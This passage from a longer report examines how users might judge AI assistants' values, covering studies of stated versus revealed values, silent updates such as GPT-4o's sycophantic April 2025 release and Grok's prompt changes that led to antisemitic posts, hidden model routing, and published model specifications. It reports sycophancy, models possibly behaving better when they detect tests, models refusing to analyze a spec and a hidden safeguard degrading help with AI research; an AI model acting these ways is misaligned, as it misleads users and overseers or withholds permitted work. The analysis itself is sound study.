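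The 3.2% is only a rough proxy for the share of messages that are contested. Zu counted anything that involved public power as political, including questions about benefits and official forms. About nine in ten political messages asked for information, writing or help with a document, and only 9.7% expressed an opinion, argued or tried to mobilize people. If that 9.7% were the only contested messages, she would need about 64,000 messages per model. But many requests for information are also contested, such as a question about what abortion does to a woman's health, and so are some nonpolitical requests, such as the nurse's question about lethal doses. The conversations also don't represent all users. In the largest of the three collections, politics came up in 2.3% of conversations from North America and 5.8% of those from sub-Saharan Africa.

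Contested messages also tend to come in clusters, which makes them less informative. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, the political share of American conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points. Someone who sends 50 messages about one election learns a lot about how her assistant handles that election but little about how it handles other contested topics, such as abortion.

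Large differences are much easier to detect. About 20 contested requests per model would distinguish a model that refuses half of them from one that refuses a tenth, and an average user sends that many in six months. Sending the same requests to both models can also help. If the stricter model refuses everything the other refuses and more, about 80 requests would distinguish refusal rates of 10% and 20%. A determined user could write these in a weekend, but hardly anyone would do so before choosing an assistant for routine work such as spreadsheets.

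### What a user's own chats leave out

Even 200 contested requests would show the bookkeeper only how a model handles requests like hers. Fairness is also hard for her to judge because it depends partly on how the model treats opposing views, which she doesn't see. A model that treats her views respectfully may treat the opposite views with the same respect or with contempt. Some models may also vary their answers based on what they can infer about the user's politics.

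Omissions are even harder to notice. A user knows that something is missing when an assistant refuses, but an answer that gives four arguments about rent control and leaves out the strongest one on one side looks complete. She would notice the gap only if she already knew the missing argument, in which case she might not have asked. Similarly, a traveler who uses one of the booking agents in *PriceBench* sees the confirmed hotel room but not the cheaper one that the agent passed over.

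### Asking the model

A user could ask an assistant what it values. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested whether the answer would be useful. They derived 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. They then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 short questions about which of two values mattered more, and used the answers to produce a stated ranking for each model.

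The researchers used 3,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, to find out which values the models acted on. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt promising trials for dying patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind it over the values behind the alternative, and a rating system like Arena's turns the wins into a ranking of the values.

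The models' stated rankings of the 16 values had little in common with the rankings they acted on. Both models placed privacy 14th when asked and first when they had to choose. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly opposite ones. With only 16 values, correlations this small are compatible with no relationship, so they don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, and another model wrote them. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar gap in 24 models between how altruistic they claimed to be and what they chose when forced to pick between two options.

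The models' responses to the dilemmas differed in ways a user would care about. Care ranked among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI grading essays for technique finds what looks like a student's coded plea for help with trouble at home. Of these four models, only Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human. A parent might well choose an AI tutor based on this difference, but few parents would ever see a situation that revealed it.

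These models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to describe themselves any better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, gave in to pushback, lied under pressure or broke rules in various situations. They also asked the models to predict those rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

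Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so the models seemed to be relying on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior at about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

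Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can predict the situations in which it misbehaves, while a buyer wants to know which of two models misbehaves more. Their results are discouraging for the buyer too, because a model's answers predicted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). If both models are describing a typical assistant rather than themselves, the buyer can't use their descriptions to choose between them.

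Some studies have found that a model's stated preferences predict its behavior in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar include *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, in this group. They object that such studies didn't check whether a generic description of an AI assistant would have predicted the behavior equally well. The objection seems fair from a buyer's point of view, because a statement that would be true of every model doesn't help a buyer tell them apart.

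### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can go unsold when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad ("lemons") and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell, even though buyers would pay that much for a car they knew was good. That leaves only lemons, and buyers who realize this won't pay more than $4,000.

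*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose AI systems in such a market. The researchers paid 330 participants to make 30 decisions each about whether a photo showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

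Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants didn't know how many. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. With full disclosure, which the researchers tried only with nine lemons, a second label on data quality identified the lemons that had high accuracy labels. The systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

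The first two columns of results below follow from this design. The third combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure.

| Lemons out of ten | Right answers when picking at random | Right answers when picking by label | Decisions left to an AI | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

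Without labels, participants should have used the AI systems every time when three were lemons and never when six or nine were. They did use the systems less when there were more lemons, but the difference was far too small. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds.

Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them pick better systems. With labels, participants facing six lemons did about as well as those facing three without labels. Full disclosure raised adoption and earnings. Participants with full disclosure got about three more answers right out of ten than those with none, and left 58% of decisions to an AI. Since they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, most of them would have earned more by using it for every decision. Erlei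 and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust kept them from doing so.

The researchers say that their measure of quality leaves out alignment with human values. Values are probably even harder to learn about from experience than quality. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, and still misjudged the market. A user who asks about immigration gets no such feedback, although she has the advantage of being able to stay with one assistant for months, which the participants couldn't do.

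Labels are less straightforward for values than for accuracy. Everyone wants a system that is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy label steers all buyers the same way. A label giving a model's refusal rate would lead a novelist to choose one model and the parent of a depressed teenager to choose another. Such a label would still be useful, but it would have to describe the model without rating it as better or worse.

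Akerlof's spiral seems unlikely to play out in full, and the experiment couldn't test it because the sellers were simulated and the price was fixed. People can see that an assistant writes good code and will pay for that, so capable models won't disappear as the good cars did. More likely, providers will spend their money on what users can see. A company that spends heavily on making its model even-handed may be unable to charge more than one that only claims to have done so.

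### Borrowed knowledge

Users can also learn about a model's values from news, reviews and one another. The 6,200 messages that would take one person more than four and a half years to send are about what 240 average users send in a week. If somebody collects and compares the answers, everyone else can read the result in a few minutes.

The answers people choose to share are a skewed sample, however. Zu found politics in 18.7% of conversations that users had shared by public link, compared with 3.3% in a collection of ordinary ChatGPT use. So people see contested answers much sooner through sharing than through their own use. But people probably share the answers that amused or angered them, and a screenshot of an absurd refusal doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

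Users who never read any of this may still benefit from those who do. Suppose a provider earns $5 a month from each subscriber and could save 25 cents of that by testing its model less carefully for flattery. If 5% of subscribers noticed and left, the provider would lose about as much as it saved. A few attentive users can therefore protect everyone else, as informed movers might protect a town's other residents.

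This works best when attentive users want the same things as everyone else. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that restaurant hygiene report cards improved kitchen hygiene and drew diners to cleaner restaurants. Nearly all users want an assistant that doesn't deceive them, just as all diners want a clean kitchen. But the review also describes how public report cards in health care led some providers to select their patients, which can improve a score without improving the care.

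The provider must also be unable to treat attentive users differently from everyone else. An AI provider can adjust its model's behavior for each account, whereas a restaurant can't easily keep its kitchen clean for only one table. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, and Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule this out in their own results. Finally, attentive users must be willing to cancel their subscriptions, not just take their contested questions elsewhere.

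Users who pay attention to a model's contested values can make things worse for users who don't. People who read comparisons of how chatbots discuss abortion probably hold stronger views on it than most users. If most of these readers favor one side, a provider that fears losing them has a reason to move its model toward that side. A bookkeeper who never asks the model about abortion may not notice the change.

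## Changes to model behavior after users have chosen

A user who compares two assistants' refusals by sending each one 6,200 messages is assuming that neither model changes in the meantime, which is unlikely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. A *silent update* is a change that a provider makes to a model's behavior without notice, under the same product name.

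### What can change under one name

A provider can replace the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. New weights can affect any answer, and users may or may not get a release note. An outsider can detect the change by comparing answers to the same questions from before and after, but she must have saved the earlier answers because the old model usually disappears from the app.

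Changing the system prompt is quicker. If the provider publishes its prompts, anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Otherwise, outsiders can look for changes only in the model's answers.

The provider can also change the safety filters around a model without changing the model itself. These filters often include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden material. An Anthropic help page lists the subjects that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 cover, and records a change to the biology classifier on August 6, 2026. A drug researcher might notice such a change within hours, but our bookkeeper probably never would.

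Finally, the provider's software can *route* a message, or pass it to a different model from the one the user selected. The app may display a notice. If it doesn't, users may still detect a change in speed or style, and the technical data their software receives sometimes includes the name of the model that answered.

Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behavior. If an assistant stops discussing abortion, any of the four steps could be the cause.

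### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. In post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

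Some invented numbers show how this could favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the older signals combined and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 9.0 to 8.6. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 11.0 to 10.5. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

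OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive reactions.

Those users judged the update as a whole. They may have enjoyed the flattery, or liked the more recent information enough to overlook the flattery, and OpenAI published no figures that would distinguish these explanations. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

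OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, but the fault was unusually obvious. Users would probably have taken much longer to notice a small shift in how the model discussed immigration.

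OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. It also said it would test for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests looked good.

A later update suggests that OpenAI's disclosure improved. On October 3, 2025, the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the change had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. But OpenAI didn't publish the addendum until October 27, more than three weeks after the update.

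### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted in replies on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt on May 14. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it has a public collection of them.

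xAI itself made the next big change. On July 4, Elon Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice. PolitiFact reports that over the same weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon complained that Grok had turned to the right, including in an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

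Late on July 7, another update accidentally restored some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, until xAI disabled it on X. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said Grok had echoed extremist posts because the instructions told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

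Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this last line didn't appear in xAI's published prompt history. Someone who read the published prompts in early July would therefore have missed an instruction that xAI later blamed. xAI uploaded its prompts by hand, and Willison urged it to publish every new prompt automatically.

xAI changed the prompt again on July 11 and restored an earlier one on July 15. Anyone who used Grok on X from July 6 to July 15 was therefore dealing with at least four sets of instructions in ten days. After users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI also told the model not to base its answers on his stated beliefs, as Willison reported.

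Grok's mobile usage rose nearly 40% that July, according to Moore and Zhao (2025) in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ariel (2025) estimated in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* that the app's monthly revenue after store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August.

These figures don't show that users approved of the new instructions. xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, on July 9 and animated companions on July 14, and Musk promoted the new features heavily. Some users may have left in disgust while more arrived for the companions. The figures cover the mobile app, whereas the antisemitic posts appeared on X.

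### Answers from another model

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a more careful model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

Later that month, users found that ChatGPT was switching models in much more ordinary conversations. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and their technical data, and found that some replies came from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. When the user asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, the model the user had selected answered, but gpt-5-chat-safety answered the same request when the user first praised ChatGPT by a pet name.

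Lex's analysis is self-published and openly hostile to OpenAI, and one pair of messages can't establish a rule. But the model names in the data are good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, and OpenAI confirmed it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that this category of topics was broader than "acute distress" and that users weren't told about a switch unless they asked.

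OpenAI had a reasonable case for the router, since a person in crisis may need a more careful model than the one she chose for recipes. But a user who has no reason to suspect a switch won't ask about it. Even if a provider routes only a few sensitive messages, those may be the ones where values matter most. The chosen model may then handle all of a user's spreadsheets while a different model answers her sensitive questions.

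In February 2026, a programmer using GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. His logs, posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), showed that an older model, GPT-5.2, had answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company rerouted some requests to guard against misuse in hacking. At one point, OpenAI notified users of the rerouting only in a test version of its command-line tool, and said it would add the notice to its other programs within days.

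In June, Anthropic faced complaints about a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that affected requests about developing advanced language models. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), joked that the model would help with Alzheimer's research while "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized on June 11 and said it would now visibly route flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about hacking and biology. When a safeguard is hidden, users may think the model lacks skill when the company has deliberately limited it. They may then switch to a more capable model without realizing that they were objecting to Anthropic's values.

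### Measuring drift

The same confusion can affect studies of *drift*, or change in a model's behavior over time. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 chemistry problems in January and 70 in June. It may have become worse at chemistry, or it may now refuse 20 problems that it could still solve. A researcher who reports only the totals can't tell a change in capability from a change in values. It would help to count refusals separately and to reword the refused problems to see whether the model can still solve them.

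The New York Times avoided much of this difficulty by testing Grok on political questions and varying only the instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked the model 41 questions through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

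By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, was much more neutral. This is strong evidence that the prompts affected Grok's politics, although Musk evidently couldn't move every answer in the direction he wanted. However, the test was a reconstruction, and couldn't include instructions that xAI hadn't published or the surrounding posts that Grok reads on X.

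An audit that measures only a model's average political lean can miss changes between versions. In an experiment with 7,500 conversations, Timoneda randomly varied the politics that a simulated user revealed before asking a question. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, but the newer Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives, even though the model's average position stayed flat.

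Regular audits would catch more changes, but they also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests a model every month and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The auditor should therefore repeat a surprising result before announcing that a provider has quietly changed its model.

### Who can keep an old version

Developers who pay for a model through an API have more control than app users because they name the model in their own code. The name can refer to a dated version, such as the gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 in the programmer's logs. Sample code in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* also lets developers name the model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in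 your conversation with Opus 5*.

Providers have good reason to offer developers this control. A company that has tested its customer-service bot with one version doesn't want the bot to behave differently the next morning. App users buy a service that the provider manages, and it is simpler to run one current version for everyone. Having a single version also protects users. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone in a day, which would have been harder if people who enjoyed it had been able to keep it.

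Even using a dated version of a model doesn't prevent every change in behavior. Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Fable 5, so a developer who keeps the same model and prompt may still get different results after a classifier changes. Providers also eventually retire old versions, so developers can only postpone a change.

App users depend mostly on what providers tell them. For example, OpenAI reported in ChatGPT's release notes that subscribers to the cheap Go plan now get a smaller voice model instead of the full one. Subscribers can learn from this that the model has changed, but not whether it handles contested questions differently. Published prompts give more detail on values, but they may be incomplete, as in Grok's case, and they don't cover new weights. With Anthropic's visible fallbacks, users learn of a switch when it affects them, which is probably more useful than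 a notice they have to look up.

### January's choice and June's model

Suppose the bookkeeper compared two assistants' answers on abortion in January and subscribed to the one she preferred. If it was updated as often as GPT-4o, it would have had about two major updates by June, as well as any changes to its prompt and filters. Her choice shows something about what she thought of the January model, but it is no evidence that she consents to the June model's behavior, which she had no chance to examine.

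A provider could count each monthly renewal as a new choice of the model. That is fair if the user has noticed the changes, but someone who asked about abortion once, in January, probably hasn't noticed that the model now answers differently. Agreeing to let the provider update the product also doesn't mean she approves of the changes, just as a patient who lets a clinic replace her doctor hasn't thereby approved of the new one.

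Better notice would make her renewal more informative. The provider could tell her in June that the assistant would now refuse certain letters, and show her examples before her next payment.

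## Published model specifications as a basis for comparison

A user wouldn't need to send thousands of test messages if she could read what a provider wants its models to do and trust that they do it. A document that describes this intended behavior is called a *model specification*. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version Claude's constitution. If these documents worked like food labels, users could compare what models refuse to do as easily as they compare prices.

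### What providers publish

OpenAI's latest Model Spec is dated October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values OpenAI built it around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), applied to all the models that power OpenAI's products, including the API. OpenAI released the text with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) under a CC0 license, which lets anyone copy or adapt it without permission.

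*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counts 405 rules in the document's August 18, 2026 version. Of these, 190 are "root" rules, which no user or developer can override, and 108 are guidelines, the weakest kind of default.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in January 2026 under the same license. Its main authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words. It reads more like an essay than a rulebook, because Anthropic spends much of it explaining its reasons. Anthropic notes that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document.

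Other companies publish less that would help someone choose a model. xAI posts Grok's system prompts, which are instructions for one product at a particular time. Google has a much shorter set of guidelines for its Gemini app, and Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have usage policies or terms. A usage policy mainly lists what customers may not do with a model, such as build weapons, so it would not tell the bookkeeper how the model will discuss abortion.

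### Four requests under both documents

If a user asks for its opinion on abortion, OpenAI's assistant should by default give an objective answer. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one. In one of OpenAI's new examples, someone who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to give balanced information on such questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. If pressed, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. The two companies agree on nearly everything a user would notice here, so a user who wants an assistant that takes a side won't find one described in either document.

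Next, the user wants to put her retirement savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for a letter to the bank. OpenAI wants its models to raise consequences she may have overlooked and help her reflect, without treating their prediction of what she will eventually want as a decision she has made. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and to lean toward autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person choosing it. Both assistants should therefore write the letter. She can't tell from either document whether the warning will be one sentence or three paragraphs, or whether it will come before or after the letter, though these details may well decide which assistant she prefers.

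The third user has told her assistant to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and now orders a chocolate cake. OpenAI's guidance covers this exact case, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception and place the order if she says yes. If she orders cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask. Anthropic offers no comparable example, but it asks Claude to consider what kind of reliance a person would endorse on reflection, which could justify one polite question or a firmer refusal.

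The last user lives in a country that bans discussion of a massacre by its army, and she asks a model what happened. Under OpenAI's rules, answers about fundamental human rights violations should clearly state that these are wrong. Two other rules require the model to obey applicable law, including local law where a model runs locally, and to tell the user about anything it omits for legal reasons. But a government that bans the facts may also ban any mention of the omission, and then no answer can satisfy both of these rules. Anthropic lists political freedom, access to information and the rule of law among the things Claude should weigh, without ranking them. The user can't predict from either text what answer she will get.

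### Can users understand and compare them?

For users to choose a model based on its values, they must be able to understand its published specification, compare it with others and check whether the model follows it. The specification must also last long enough for users to rely on it, and it must change what they get.

Claude's constitution takes nearly two hours to read at an ordinary speed. In early 2025, Joanne Jang of OpenAI's model behavior team said OpenAI's Model Spec was so long that few people might have time to work through its nuances, according to an article from The Verge that the website techyes copied.

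Reading every word still wouldn't tell users what happens when rules collide. Xie and colleagues looked for such collisions in the Model Spec. They call two rules inconsistent if they have equal authority and

some situation exists in which both rules apply, but no possible response satisfies both.

The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so the researchers sorted related rules into 32 groups and had Claude Opus 5 check each group five times for conflicts. The model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

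The conflict over legal omissions is one of the five. In another, a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. One rule requires the model to condemn human rights violations when asked about them, and another requires it to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. A third case is a weaker example of conflict. A mother describes putting her child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule only permits the assistant to follow polite norms, while another prohibits flattery, so a model that declines to reassure her seems to satisfy both.

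Xie and colleagues found five conflicts among 405 rules and reported all of them to OpenAI, which responded positively and began internal discussions. Five is not many, but they include conflicts over the kind of contested request for which a user would want to consult the document.

She could ask an assistant to read the documents for her, though the same research gives reason for some caution. When the researchers gave a model the whole Model Spec and asked for contradictions, it proposed 25 across two versions of the test, and none was real. It often missed an exception a few lines away. Commercial models also often refused to analyze the document in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its models with invented ones. An assistant would probably do better at summarizing the documents, which is easier than searching for contradictions.

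However, summaries tend to lose the differences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that few people would disagree with the five values, and that the values often conflict. He sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. That contrast interests people who think about how to design AI models, but the bookkeeper would find it hard to compare one company's rules with another's account of good character.

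Worked examples are easier to compare because they resemble what a user would see on her screen. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. If both companies published answers to the same hundred difficult requests, a user could compare their answers to the ten that mattered to her.

### Do the models follow them?

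Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six providers against published specifications. They split each document into separate statements, had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge whether each answer complied. They focused mainly on whether a company's models follow its own document when judged by its own models, which seems the least a customer could expect. Compliance differed between providers by up to 20 percent.

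Such scores are hard to use when choosing a model, even apart from the age of the models tested. A model will comply almost perfectly with a specification that asks only for thoughtful answers, but will sometimes fail to meet one that requires both sides of every political dispute. A user who picks the higher score might therefore get the model whose specification demands less. AI judges may also miss faults they share with the models they are judging.

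In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly as in the rest. A model with a high overall compliance score could therefore still comply poorly on the questions that divide users.

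Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between models to their specifications, which contain contradictions and can be read in several ways. Xie and colleagues object that models can also disagree because their training or abilities differ. A test based on disagreement will also miss a contradiction if all the models resolve it the same way. Both points are fair, but a buyer has less reason than a researcher to care about the cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that models from different companies consistently favored different values. Knowing those differences would help a buyer choose, but she would learn about them from the models' answers, not from the specifications.

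Outsiders can now do some of this checking, because OpenAI has released a set of test prompts, apparently grouped by rule, and a method for scoring the answers. But nobody outside the company knows which version of the Model Spec a given model was trained on. If a model breaks a rule in the October version, its training may have failed, or it may have been trained on the August version.

### How long do they last?

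OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The version of October 29, 2026 brings the total to five in less than 14 months, or about one every three and a half months. At that rate, a user who kept ChatGPT for two years would see about seven.

Most revisions added detail. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section to discourage emotional dependence on the assistant. In December it added principles for users under 18. A year after the October changes, it removed most of its guidance on style, including its sections on curiosity and love for humanity. Mowshowitz objects that love for humanity is not a matter of style. Someone who chose ChatGPT for its warmth might agree, since the specification no longer has a section on that part of its character.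 Objectivity on political questions remained a default, and Mowshowitz judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and keeps a public list of changes, and the CC0 license lets anyone keep a copy of an old text. Users can therefore find out what has changed in the document, which they often can't do when a provider changes the model itself. They have less assurance that future versions will be published in full. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that publishing the full document means little unless the company also commits to keep doing so, because it could otherwise move the real rules into a private document without breaking any promise. The commenter also wanted companies to disclose the rules for models they use only internally, though that matters more to the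 public than to someone choosing an assistant.

### Do they change what users get?

There is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on its document. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training, and the company published the full constitution the following January.

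Anthropic's constitution was shaping Claude before customers could read it, so publishing it didn't change the product. *Claude's new constitution* also warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the text. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of its guidelines, and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it. A customer who subscribed to ChatGPT on October 30 because of the new text would have got a model that didn't yet fully follow it.

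A model can stray far from its written rules. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, even though the company's Model Spec already had a rule against this. The rule didn't prevent the mistake, but it made the new behavior harder for OpenAI to defend as a matter of taste.

### Who reads them?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many users know that these documents exist. The closest available figure is the view count of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that asked whether a new Model Spec meant ChatGPT would write adult content. That thread had 94,443 views, while four others with the same tag had between 248 and 549 each. Even if every view came from a different person, the viewers would be about one in 5,300 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring, and they had opened a discussion of one rule rather than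 the document itself.

People's treatment of other disclosures offers only an analogy. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. Model specifications are more interesting than software licenses, and journalists write about them, but a software shopper at least sees a link to the license when paying.

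Shorter labels attract more readers, but someone has to check them. Since late 2020, Apple has required apps to carry privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves. Within weeks, a Washington Post columnist tested some apps and found that many of the labels were false. A one-page label for a model's values would have the same weakness if providers wrote their own.

Research on food labels suggests that disclosure can work even when few people act on it. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of food labeling. Labels reduced the calories people consumed by about 7%, but in the studies of manufacturers, the amount of artificial trans fat in products fell by about 64%, presumably because companies didn't want to print an embarrassing number. A provider might similarly soften a rule that would look bad in a newspaper. But few people object to removing trans fat, whereas a provider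 that changes its policy on abortion to avoid criticism from one side will invite it from the other.

### Readers who act for others

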